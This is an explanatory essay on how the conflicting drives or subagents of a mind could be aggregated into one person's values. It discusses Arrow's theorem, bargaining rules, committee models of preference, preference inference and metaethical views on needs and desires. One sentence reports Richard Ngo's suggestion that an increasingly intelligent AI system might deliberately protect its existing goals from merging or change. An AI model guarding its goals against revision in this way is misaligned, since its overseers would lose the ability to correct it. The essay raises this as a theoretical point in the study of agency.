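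A drug that lowered the valence of every thought should make both the sofa and the café less appealing. Byrnes expects this to produce symptoms much like depression. A drug that weakened only one motive would suggest separate modules, but it would also fit Byrnes's model, in which separate drives feed into a single signal. The experiment would therefore be better at detecting a shared signal than at ruling one out.

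Researchers could also compare the models using ordinary choices. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes a method that estimates a person's rewards from their behaviour, trains an artificial learner on those rewards, and checks whether it behaves like the person. Researchers could fit a model with one learner and a model with several to Anna's choices in March, then see which better predicted her choices in April. They would have to test the models on new choices because a model with enough learners can fit almost any past choices.

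## How could the aims of the parts be combined into one person's values?

Even if researchers found that a model with several learners best predicted Anna's choices in April, they wouldn't know what she values, because the learners might rank her options differently. They would also need an aggregation rule, which turns the preferences of several parts into one choice or ranking. Sotala's weighted bids are one example. Economists have studied many other rules, mostly for groups of people, and some of their results apply equally well to the parts of a person.

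### Three parts and no winner

On Friday evening Anna could go to the café, stay on the sofa or finish some work at home. Suppose one part of her wants company, another wants rest, and a third wants to get ahead in her job.

| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Café | Sofa | Work |
| Rest | Sofa | Work | Café |
| Ambition | Work | Café | Sofa |

If the parts vote on two options at a time, the café beats the sofa by two votes to one, the sofa beats work, and work beats the café. Although each part ranks the options consistently, the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whatever Anna does, most of her parts would rather she did something else.

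In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule must produce a consistent ranking of three or more options, whatever rankings the parts have. If every part prefers one option to another, the rule must rank that option higher. Its ranking of any two options must also depend only on how the parts rank those two. Arrow showed that any rule that meets these conditions must follow a single part, a "dictator", whenever that part prefers one option to another, whatever the others prefer.

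The theorem doesn't show that Anna's parts are in deadlock. If each of the three ranked the options by how close they came to its preferred noise level, majority voting would work. But any general method for deriving a person's values from the parts' rankings has to give up one of Arrow's conditions. The obvious one to give up is the restriction to rankings, since the parts might favour some options much more strongly than others.

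### Adding up the scores

Suppose only the parts that want rest and company matter this Friday, and Anna has three plans that each part can score.

| Plan | Rest | Company | Sum | Sum with rest tripled | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have an early night | 9 | 1 | 10 | 28 | 9 |
| Invite one friend round | 6 | 5 | 11 | 23 | 30 |
| Go to the café | 2 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 16 |

When we add the parts' scores, inviting a friend gets the highest total. But if we triple all the scores from the part concerned with rest, an early night gets the highest total instead. Tripling them doesn't change that part's preferences, because its scores show only how it compares its own options, just as measuring a table in feet instead of yards doesn't change its length.

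The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that avoids this problem. It picks the option with the largest product of the parts' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each part gets if they can't agree. If both parts would get nothing without an agreement, the products are those in the last column, and inviting a friend wins. Tripling the scores for rest triples every product, so inviting a friend still wins.

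The result now depends on the disagreement point. Suppose that when Anna can't decide, she lies on the sofa with her phone until midnight, which is worth 5.5 to the part that wants rest and 0 to the part that wants company. An early night then brings gains of 3.5 for the part that wants rest and 1 for the part that wants company, with a product of 3.5. Inviting a friend brings gains of 0.5 and 5, with a product of 2.5. The café leaves the part that wants rest worse off than indecision, so that part would refuse it. An early night wins because indecision already suits the part that wants rest.

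A fact about Anna's mind could determine the disagreement point, since researchers could observe what she does when she can't decide. However, what she does then changes with her circumstances. If her friends were already at the door and she couldn't decide, she would end up with company, and it would be odd if her values depended on whether they had arrived.

A common currency in the brain could set the scale. But the part of Anna that remembers her schoolfriends humiliating her might send very strong signals. By adding up the signals, we could predict what she is likely to do, but this wouldn't show that she values avoiding embarrassment most. We could instead give every part the same range, from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best. Inviting a friend would then win by 1.14 to 1. But if tiredness and dislike of noise were really two parts with the same preferences, rest would count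 twice and an early night would win by 2 to 1.71. The answer would depend on how many parts Anna has, and there may be no definite number.

### A committee of vetoes

Another response to Arrow is to stop requiring a complete ranking. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) imagines someone who prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and would rather have pepperoni and mushroom together than either alone. If she is offered a swap between pepperoni and mushroom, she keeps whichever she has. She isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would be willing to swap back and forth.

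No utility function over toppings describes this person, because it would have to rank pepperoni above, below or equal to mushroom, and none of these rankings fits someone who refuses to swap in either direction. Yet nobody can exploit her, because she refuses the swaps that would complete a circle. Someone with circular preferences might accept them, paying a little for each swap and ending up with the topping they started with.

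Wentworth points out that a committee of two could behave in the same way. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, the other cares only about getting mushrooms, and either can veto a swap. He argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that aren't circular. The method is to choose a utility function for each member so that the person prefers one option to another exactly when every member's function scores it higher. Any finite set of options needs only a finite committee.

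The committee can also represent preferences that depend on the past. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. She can't swap one for the other, so she never has to rank them. Since human behaviour depends heavily on the past, he suggests it usually resembles the choices of such a committee.

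A reader objected that a majority of subagents, or just the largest group, seemed more likely to decide what a person thinks about. Another replied that on a given question, a few subagents may each be strong enough to block a decision, and together they will look like a committee that has to be unanimous. That fits Eric's protector, which can stop him from refusing a request but doesn't influence what he has for lunch.

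Still, Wentworth's argument shows only that a committee could produce these preferences. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, describes a cause that doesn't require subagents. A person may think that several utility functions are reasonable, and reach no overall judgment when they conflict. A single system would also tend to keep what it has if switching took effort. To test this last explanation, we could offer to trade someone's pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, adding more and more mushrooms. If effort is the only obstacle, a large enough improvement should tempt her, whereas a committee member who cares only about pepperoni would veto the trade no matter how many mushrooms we added.

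### Why the committee might merge

A colleague later persuaded Wentworth that he had missed something. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members of such a committee would do better if they agreed to act as one agent with a single utility function. In their example, the two of them share a pizza and receive random offers to swap it.

| Utility to | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
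|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and if they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, David vetoes it. They therefore miss a route from mushroom to pepperoni that would leave both better off.

Suppose they expect the first offer on 20 evenings and the second on 40 others. If both gave up their vetoes, John would gain 60 units of utility and David would gain nothing. So John agrees to give up his veto, and they agree to toss a coin to decide whether David gives up his. On average, they then switch from mushroom to anchovy on 20 evenings and from anchovy to pepperoni on 20. They have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20 evenings, and each gains 20 units. Wentworth and Lorell argue that parts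 have a reason to keep making such contracts until a single utility function describes their choices.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whose work on incomplete preferences had prompted the essay, replied that the contract is unnecessary. The two could refuse any sequence of swaps when another available sequence is at least as good for both and better for one. If they know they can swap anchovy for pepperoni later, they will accept the anchovy now. They avoid the loss and still have no preference between anchovy and mushroom when nothing better is on offer. Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley thought estimates of the probabilities would be enough, and added that an agent who never notices a missed opportunity has no reason to change its preferences because of it.

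The contract also depends on a long series of offers, so that later swaps can make up for earlier losses. Another reader pointed out that if only one of two people could survive, neither would trade his life for the other's, since there would be no later swaps. Some conflicts within a person are also like this, such as a woman's decision about whether to have children, which she can't even out through later choices.

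Enforcing an agreement between parts of a mind is a further problem. The subsystems in Sotala's robot have no access to one another, so they can't make an agreement, although learning could gradually produce the same result. Ainslie's personal rules are closer to a contract, because a person who breaks one today is less likely to keep it tomorrow. But according to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, a person's prior incentives don't determine which preferences this kind of bargaining will produce. So even if the parts merge, we may be unable to predict what the person will value.

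### Procedures the parts could accept

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to work on a general theory of agency, doubts that the parts should merge into one utility function. In *Coalitional agency*, he suggests that the goals of an increasingly intelligent AI system might not merge into one because the system might deliberately protect the goals it already has. In 2025 he proposed treating agents in general as coalitions of cooperating and competing subagents, which are themselves made of smaller subagents.

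Ngo criticises a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group and all its members maximise expected utility, then under plausible conditions the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo imagines that Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value each extra cake as much as the last. A group that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities can't care about fairness between them. It gives every cake to whoever has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets the cakes, so even the smallest bribe could lead it to give them all to one person.

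One reader replied that Alice and Bob might agree beforehand to give every cake to whoever was cheaper to supply, since each could expect more cake on average. Ngo answered that this would encourage them to lie about the costs, and that the loser would want to back out. He thinks a coalition should adopt a procedure in which each member does best by being honest, such as having one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece.

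Ngo suggests choosing between values by a vote in which a random draw decides whose ballot counts. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the rule involves chance. If Anna's two parts had equal votes and each voted for its favourite plan, an early night and the café would be equally likely. The part that wants rest could expect a score of (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5, and the part that wants company (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5. Inviting a friend is worth 6 and 5 to them, so both would do better if both voted for it. This procedure reaches the compromise without comparing their scales. Ngo admits that it also gives the parts a reason to start from extreme positions to win concessions.

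A procedure for combining the parts' aims needs to keep the parts honest only if they can behave strategically. Ngo expects any goal that learns from experience to develop ways of winning conflicts. This is plausible in a crude sense, since a signal might grow stronger just because strong signals have brought results. But the evidence on hunger and loneliness doesn't show that subsystems exaggerate to influence a bargain.

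In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when every part gains by joining a whole. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities, which stand for both what it expects and what it wants, and score each outcome by the logarithm of its probability. To get the whole's probabilities, they raise each part's probabilities to a power that reflects the part's weight, multiply the results together for each outcome, and rescale them to add up to 1.

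Suppose both of Anna's parts give a 90% probability to inviting a friend. The part that wants rest gives 8% to an early night and 2% to the café, and the other part does the reverse. With equal weights, the whole gives about 92% to inviting a friend and 4% to each alternative. Each part's average score rises from about −0.375 to −0.360, so both gain. The parts can't both gain when there are only two outcomes. For example, if one part gives the café 60% and the other gives it 80%, the whole gives it a probability in between, which is better for the first part and worse for the second. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of parts, no choice of weights would benefit them all.

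The score comes from how engineers train language models, and it suits people less well. Anna can expect a miserable evening without wanting one. The score also favours certainty, since a part that gives one plan a 90% probability would score best if that plan were guaranteed. Some of the "gain" therefore comes from making behaviour more predictable, even though a real desire for rest or company needn't involve predictability.

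Jan Kulveit wants a theory that describes parts and wholes with the same kind of mathematical object. In *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024), a dialogue with the AI system Claude, he says the theory should also describe conflicts between levels, and cases where the whole gains power at the expense of its parts. He compares the subject today to the understanding of conflict before game theory, when people knew useful things about war and board games but had no common mathematics for them. He particularly hopes for a way to express what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts. He says some people live under something like an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while he tries to make his own desires trust the whole.

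A critical reader offered a simple model of when several agents count as one. In this model, a choice is intentional if it is the single best choice for some set of beliefs and goals. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails by tossing a coin. Each could have a good reason to do this, such as believing that the other would exploit any predictable choice. But no shared goal makes two random tosses the single best plan for the pair, so they are two agents. The reader thought a fuller answer might let AI researchers treat a person as a single agent, even if she is made of several. Kulveit's question is still open, though, and neither this model nor Lee and colleagues' model explains what kindness between levels would be.

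### What behaviour can't reveal

According to *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015), we typically can't avoid these theoretical disputes by looking for the parts and the rule that best fit what Anna does, unless we limit the number of parts. Without a limit, even a researcher who knows exactly how the parts' preferences combine can typically explain any set of choices by adding more parts.

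Ambrus and Rozen measure irrationality by counting certain inconsistencies. For example, Anna might choose the sofa over the café when those are her only options, but choose the café once work becomes a third option. The number of inconsistencies a model is guaranteed to explain rises in proportion to its number of selves. In their 2012 working paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, they found that under a further assumption about scale, at most five selves are generally enough to explain each inconsistency. Four inconsistencies would therefore need no more than about twenty selves, but a model that needs that many explains very little. The number of parts has to come from other evidence, such as the separate neurons for hunger and thirst.

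Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem doesn't depend on having many parts. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. If Anna stays on the sofa, she may be a good planner who wants to rest. She could equally hate resting and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants. Or she might want nothing and just behave this way.

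More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't help either. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so the absurd account of Anna is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd accounts are probably simpler, because a sensible one has to include the details of human error. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine.

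People still often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. In *Literature Review*, a survey of theories of human values by AI safety researchers, Turchin and Denkenberger describe Armstrong's later suggestion that we could treat regret as evidence of what a person really wanted. They point out that someone might regret every choice they make.

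Evidence from the brain can help rule out the absurd accounts, since a planner that reversed every aim would need a mechanism to do so. It helps less with Anna's fear of embarrassment, because we could trace that fear to particular neurons and a particular afternoon at school and still not know whether to call it one of her values or a mistake that interferes with them.

### Frankfurt and the desires people identify with

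In Harry Frankfurt's view, a person identifies with one of their conflicting desires by wanting it to be the one that moves them. His 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" describes an unwilling drug addict who wants the drug but also wants to abstain. The addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he identifies with that desire. If he acts on the craving instead, he doesn't have the will he wants, and Frankfurt says that a force other than his own has moved him.

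On this view, combining the two desires is a mistake, so there is no need to find a common scale for them. A craving three times as strong would make the addict more likely to take the drug, but it wouldn't change which desire he endorses.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is still only a desire, so it isn't clear why it should count as what the whole person wants. Perhaps it is just what another part wants. A third-level desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt later answered that a person identifies with a desire if they are satisfied with it, meaning they have no interest in changing how things stand. Being satisfied isn't a further desire, so the series of levels ends there.

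But Eric might have been satisfied with his agreeable nature for years only because he was afraid to change it. A person can also side with the worse motive. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, but he believes he is doing wrong and condemns himself for it. If he identifies with his conscience, then on Frankfurt's account his loyalty to Jim is an outside force, although most readers think it shows what he really cares about.

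So Frankfurt's account does side with one part, but he could accept this and say that taking sides is what a person does. This reply is convincing for the addict, who knows both desires well. But when fear or a bad upbringing determines which side someone takes, their identification is evidence of what they value, not proof. Gloor's life goals have the same problem because they also depend on identification.

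### Korsgaard's constitution

Christine Korsgaard tries to account for the whole person without identifying them with one of the parts. In "Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant" (1999), she rejects what she calls the Combat Model, in which reason and passion fight and the winner determines what the person does. She asks who the person is in this model, since if they are neither reason nor passion, they seem to be only the place where the two fight.

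She finds a better model in Plato's comparison of the soul to a city. Appetite makes proposals, reason decides whether to act on them, and spirit carries out the decision. When a legislature passes a law, the law belongs to the whole nation, not just the legislators, because the constitution gives them that job. Similarly, if tiredness inclines Anna towards the sofa but she considers this and decides on the café, the decision belongs to her as a whole, because in this model the person is the constitution and reason is only one of the offices within it.

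Like Ngo, Korsgaard thinks a procedure unifies an agent, so she doesn't need a scale for comparing rest with company. Her procedure isn't neutral, however. Reason always makes the final decision, and because Plato gives it a love of learning, it has an interest in some of the cases it judges. If, for ten years, a scholar's reason rejected every proposal to rest, the scholar would still formally have a constitution, but it would work like Kulveit's internal dictatorship.

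Korsgaard argues for giving reason this role because someone who acts on each desire as it comes stays coherent only as long as those desires happen not to conflict. When they do conflict, acting on one undoes what was done to satisfy another. This is a good reason to have some lasting authority, but a person obsessed with revenge also has a lasting authority, and their actions may be perfectly coherent. Korsgaard therefore answers the charge better than Frankfurt does, but only if reason takes fair account of the other parts' aims. The idea of a constitution doesn't by itself guarantee that.

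### Do human values exist?

Each of these proposals gets one set of values by adding something that the parts don't supply, such as a scale, a disagreement point or an authority that decides. Alexey Turchin takes a more radical view in his essay *AI Alignment Problem* (2019), arguing that human values can be a useful way to describe people but don't exist as a separate thing in the mind that someone could find and copy.

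Turchin and Denkenberger reviewed theories of human values by 22 authors. The theories range from a couple of basic drives to a vast network of links between concepts and rewards. In some, values are inside the brain, while in others they exist only in behaviour. Turchin and Denkenberger take the number of well-supported theories as a sign that the nature of human values is hard to define. They also think it is rather arbitrary to call some mental processes "values" and others "biases" or "knowledge".

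Disagreement about something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, since scientists once had rival theories of heat. The point about arbitrary labels is stronger, and it fits both Armstrong and Mindermann's result and Benson-Tilsen's view that a friendship is spread across a person's memory, attention and skills. If a value has to be an entry in a single ranking stored somewhere in the brain, Turchin is probably right that people don't have values. But something can be real without clear boundaries, and Anna's loyalty to her friends affects her life in large and fairly predictable ways.

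The survey cites Armstrong's example of someone who doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, but each year wants to live another year. On her hundredth birthday, these desires will conflict. She sincerely has both, but there may be no fact yet about which would express her values.

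## Does meeting a need make something good?

If values grow out of needs, that would help explain why Anna is loyal to her friends, but it would not settle whether they deserve her loyalty.

Philosophers usually credit David Hume with the point that premises about what is the case don't by themselves imply anything about what ought to be the case. "Anna should make time for her friends" doesn't follow from "company meets a human need" unless someone adds a premise, for instance that people should meet their needs. Psychologists can test whether company meets a human need, but no experiment would establish the added premise.

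At the start of the twentieth century, G. E. Moore called attempts to define goodness in other terms the "naturalistic fallacy". According to *The Many Moral Realisms* (2014), the theories that best reconciled morality with a scientific view of the world suddenly all seemed to depend on this fallacy. Moore pointed out that people can sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good, whereas nobody who understands the words would ask whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. People can also sensibly ask whether something that meets a need is good. But Moore's test shows only that "good" and "meets a need" differ in meaning. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, people could sensibly ask whether it was. Goodness might still consist in meeting needs, though someone would have to argue for it.

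Knowing what caused an attitude can matter when the cause was a mistake. If a man distrusts his neighbour only because he once mistook her for a thief he had seen on the news, learning this should weaken his distrust. Anna's need for company isn't a mistake of that kind, so tracing her loyalty to that need gives her no obvious reason to abandon her friends.

### Dominance and revenge

Martin runs an office and humiliates his junior colleagues in meetings. He feels respected afterwards, and becomes anxious and low if he goes long without doing it. Psychologists disagree about whether status is a need, but suppose it is, and that humiliating people meets it. If meeting a need were enough to make an action good, it would be good for Martin to keep humiliating his colleagues.

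One reply distinguishes a need from the things that satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of recreation, which one person gets from music while another has to walk in the mountains. Perhaps Martin needs respect, which he could earn by being good at his job. The reply works if he does need respect, but not if he needs to be above other people, because every way of meeting that need leaves somebody below him.

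Revenge raises a similar problem. In 2004, Dominique de Quervain and colleagues scanned men who could punish a partner for cheating them in a game. Punishing the cheat activated the dorsal striatum, a region involved in reward, and men with stronger activity there paid more to punish. But in 2008, Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people who punished a cheat felt worse afterwards than people who had no chance to, although others who imagined the situation predicted the opposite. So some vengeful people may be wrong about their own interests. Even if revenge had made them feel better, that wouldn't have shown that they were right to take it.

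The most plausible view is that humiliating people is good for Martin in one respect and bad overall, because of what it does to his colleagues. But then something has to determine how much their suffering counts against his need, and the subsystems that meet his needs give it very little weight.

### Wiggins on harm

In "Claims of Need" (1985), David Wiggins argued that needs carry a moral weight that wants lack, because people are harmed when they go without what they need. Barry objected that every need is a need for some end, so only the end matters.

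Barry seems right that needs would not matter if harm did not. Wiggins can accept this and still distinguish the need for food from an arsonist's need for a match, which ends when he gives up his plan. Nobody can stop needing food by giving up an aim. Needs matter most to Wiggins when going without would cause serious harm and the person has little prospect of changing the need or making do with something else.

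On Wiggins's definition, as Colton sets it out, a person needs something if they have it in every realistic future in which they escape harm, provided there is at least one such future. What counts as realistic depends on technology, politics and social norms, among other things. For example, people need money for shoes partly because stealing shoes is unacceptable.

Under this last condition, if humiliating colleagues is unacceptable, no acceptable future includes it, so Martin can't need to do it, however miserable he would be otherwise. But the definition gives this answer only because someone has already decided what is acceptable. Wiggins's needs can support moral conclusions partly because moral standards helped determine what counts as a need, so they don't show how to derive values from facts alone.

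The definition has other problems. Colton imagines someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. They seem to need a campfire, and to need warm clothes, but the definition counts neither as a need because they could escape harm with only the other. The definition also implies that someone needs to skip a painful dental appointment tomorrow, because that is the only way to avoid harm that day. Colton's own analysis avoids both results by comparing how well the person's life would go with the thing and without it. On that analysis, humiliating people could be one of Martin's needs if his life would otherwise go badly enough. That seems a more accurate account of his psychology, but it means that a need doesn't automatically deserve to be met.

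Harry Frankfurt's view of needs leads to the same difficulty. He held that a need has moral force if it comes from a desire the person can't get rid of, such as an addiction, because the person suffers when the need goes unmet. If Martin can't stop wanting to dominate people, his frustration may give others a reason to help him, but the best help might be to change the desire.

### What a better-informed self would want

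*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) starts from wants instead of needs. The wants that count are those a person would want their actual self to have if they were fully rational and informed. For example, Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he were fully rational and knew everything about his condition, he would want his actual self to want water or another clear liquid. So clear liquids are good for Lonnie, even if he doesn't think so.

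Needs matter here because the better-informed Lonnie would take them into account. They also help explain how people learn what is good for them. If Lonnie happens to drink something clear and recovers, he may want clear drinks the next time he feels that way, even if he never understands why. In Railton's theory, a person's good can therefore shape their wants through experience, as one would expect of a real feature of the world.

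Railton extends this idea to morality, which he thinks concerns what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. If a fully informed Martin still wanted to dominate his office, doing so would be good for him but morally wrong, because his colleagues' interests count as much as his.

Martin might not care that he is acting wrongly. Railton discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who breaks promises and steals whenever it suits him. The knave can agree that he is unjust and add, "But what is that to me?" He believes in justice just as he believes in wealth and power, and uses the idea to work out whom he can cheat. Hume thought that moral facts, if there were any, would have to give every rational person a reason to act. Railton denies this, so he can say that Martin is acting wrongly without having to prove that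 Martin is irrational. Railton admits that his view may not make morality "serious enough" for people who want it to have more authority.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that the theory works even for a person's own good. Water is good for Lonnie only as a means to health, so Zhuang considers something good in itself. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his flat. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell that a better-informed David would want him to go. If no one but the better-informed David could know, David's good seems to depend on his own opinion, and the account becomes circular. If we infer it from David's present love of music, his good depends on his existing desires. And if we infer it from tastes he would acquire with more information, it isn't clear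 why those tastes should matter to David as he is now.

The charge of circularity is the weakest part of the argument, because there can be a fact about what David would want even if nobody else can discover it. The worry about David's present self is more serious. Railton can answer part of it, since the better-informed David is supposed to choose on behalf of the actual David, and wouldn't send him to a concert he wouldn't enjoy. But suppose information alone would turn Anna into someone who no longer cared about her friends. She could reasonably ask why that person should judge what is good for her.

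### Brain systems for wanting and caring

Timothy Schroeder argues in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that desiring something for its own sake consists in the brain using its representation of that thing to produce reward, the signal from which it learns. On his view, desire typically causes pleasure and action but does not consist in them. If he is right, neuroscientists could in principle discover that a man who says he wants to end hunger mostly desires praise.

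In 1993, Warren Quinn imagined a man who feels driven to turn on every radio he sees, although he doesn't want to hear anything. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, the urge alone is not a desire. If the man's brain produced reward whenever a radio was on, he would have a genuine desire, but it would still be hard to see what reason he had to satisfy it. Another philosopher, Mark Schroeder, argues in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) that reasons do depend on desires. If one person loves dancing and another hates it, the dancing at a party gives only the first a reason to go. This theory of reasons could be true or false whether or not Timothy Schroeder is right about the brain.

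In *Braintrust* (2011), Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works closely with neuroscience, argues that morality grew out of the brain systems that make mammals care. Animals had to look after themselves long before there were mammals. In mammals, evolution extended this care to helpless young, and in some species to mates, relatives and companions, partly through hormones such as oxytocin. People can also understand each other, learn customs and solve social problems, and moral rules are some of the solutions they have found.

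Churchland relied partly on research on voles. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while montane voles do not, and prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in one of the brain's reward regions. But in 2023, Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported that prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors still formed pairs. This is evidence against oxytocin being essential, but Churchland's broader claim requires only some biological system for attachment.

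Philosophers usually criticise Churchland for explaining why people care without showing whom they ought to care about. Attachment is strongest towards family and friends, and Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own group. A system like that could support nepotism as easily as kindness. Churchland replies that people seldom deduce what they ought to do. Instead, they weigh facts, feelings and customs together until they find a course that fits reasonably well, as they do with other practical problems. This is a fair description of how Anna might decide whether to lie for a friend. But a family of gangsters could decide in the same way and be satisfied with the result. To criticise them, Churchland has to appeal to the interests of their victims, and the gangsters' attachments don't extend to those people.

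### Good by one's own lights

Gloor's theory of life goals is meant to describe what matters to people, so it assumes that whatever is good for someone has to appeal to them by their own standards. He doesn't argue for this directly. He thinks it is the view that remains once he has ruled out the other things "good" could mean.

He admires Railton's attempt to base morality on what is good for individuals, but he thinks that what is good for a person is often under-defined. If doing good impartially means adding up what is good for each person, he thinks the total must be under-defined too.

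A follower of Railton could reply that we should give people what they prefer, whatever that is. Gloor has several objections. People are not unified agents, so it often isn't clear what counts as a person's preference. The rule also doesn't settle which people to bring into existence, or whether we may create beings who are always miserable but prefer that to never having lived. And satisfying people's preferences is not the same as caring for them. An activist may want fewer animals to suffer even if the work makes her unhappy, so helping her succeed may not benefit her. Gloor thinks the rule is better suited to cooperation between people with different goals than to altruism.

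A realist can accept much of this. Railton himself says that no single kind of life is likely to suit everyone, and that nobody can know in advance how precise the answers to moral questions will be. People need different diets, but that doesn't make nutrition a matter of opinion. So differences between people don't show that any one person's good is under-defined. Gloor's better evidence is that one person can look at the same choice in two ways and find both ways acceptable.

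Even then, it may be clear whether a policy does more good than harm overall when its effect on each person is unclear. Suppose a policy would benefit Alice by between 4 and 6 units, depending on how we understand her good, and harm Bob by between 1 and 2. It does more good than harm on every interpretation. If it would instead harm Bob by between 3 and 7, whether it does more good than harm depends on the interpretation. A realist could say that there are moral facts about policies of the first sort, but that in some cases of the second sort there is no fact.

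The remaining disagreement is partly about words. In *Moral Anti-Realism*, Gloor says that morality is "real" but under-defined, and he accepts that some answers are plainly wrong. He reserves the name "moral realism" for more ambitious views. One such view, which Railton never claimed, is that all well-informed and careful thinkers would settle on the same detailed account of doing good.

### Does evolution undermine our values?

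Some realists make a stronger claim than Railton. *debate morality is objective*, the opening statement in an online debate, argues that there are "stance independent" moral truths, meaning truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. The fact that someone has arms is stance independent in this sense. On this view, cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it after careful thought.

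Sharon Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) challenges this view. People tend to think they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and return favours. Natural selection probably helped to produce these tendencies, because creatures that had them left more descendants. If humans had evolved under different conditions, they might have valued quite different things. Darwin suggested that people raised like hive bees would think it a sacred duty for sisters to kill their brothers.

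Street asks how this influence is related to the stance-independent truth. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led people to value the right things. A realist might say that people who could detect moral truths survived better. But biologists don't need moral truths to explain why parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants, because the care itself is enough to explain it.

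Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. Anna's reasons for acting follow from her own values, once she has removed any inconsistencies and false beliefs. This view fits well with a theory that traces values to needs, since it doesn't require needs to point to anything beyond the person. But Street accepts the unwelcome consequence that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above everything else would have reason to torture people, though the rest of us would have reason to stop him.

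Street's critics reply that the argument would discredit too much. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have used evolutionary explanations to cast doubt on some moral intuitions, such as favouring people close to us, while keeping a concern for everyone's well-being. In "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" (2011), Guy Kahane objects that evolution also explains why people think pain is bad for them. If an evolutionary origin discredits loyalty to one's family, it should also discredit the belief that hunger and loneliness matter. Attitudes based on needs would be among the first discredited, because natural selection shaped the mechanisms behind them so directly.

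Street can answer that her argument discredits these attitudes only if they are supposed to match truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Anna's concern about being lonely doesn't have to match any such truth. Singer and Greene can't give this answer if they believe that well-being matters independently of what anyone thinks, so Kahane's objection is much more damaging to them.

David Enoch offers realists a way to avoid the coincidence. Suppose survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushed people towards valuing what helped them survive, so it also pushed them towards valuing something good, without anyone having to detect moral truths. The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a moral truth to show that people can be trusted about moral truths. He could reply that people also have to use their eyes to check whether their eyes are reliable. But eyesight can fail that check,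 as when someone reaches for a cup and misses it. It is less clear how a value judgment could fail a similar check.

### When a value costs someone what they need

Clara is a painter who skips meals and sees nobody for weeks to finish a series of pictures. She doesn't expect them to bring her money or praise. Her health is getting worse, and a friend tells her she is making a mistake.

On Wiggins's view, Clara needs food and probably company, whatever she thinks about them. She would be wrong to deny this, but not necessarily wrong to care more about the pictures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from James Griffin, in which scholars would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment that would improve their health. The equipment would meet a need and the extension would satisfy only a well-informed desire, yet it would be odd to insist on giving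 them the equipment. Needs may be a better guide to what strangers owe Clara than to what she should do with her own life.

Railton would ask what Clara would want for her actual self if she knew how the pictures turn out and what ten more years of this would do to her. If she would want her actual self to stop, the friend is right. But this is hard to learn from experience. Lonnie can find out within hours that milk was a bad idea, whereas Clara may not find out whether she should have stopped until it is too late to live differently.

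Timothy Schroeder's theory could show that Clara desires the pictures for their own sake, but not whether she should. Churchland would expect Clara's concern for herself to compete with her concern for her work, and would have no formula for deciding between them. For Gloor and Street, Clara can be mistaken only by her own standards. She might wrongly believe that hunger improves her painting, or care more about living to see her daughter grow up than she has admitted to herself. If she has made no mistake of this kind, her friend can be sad about her choice but has no error to correct.

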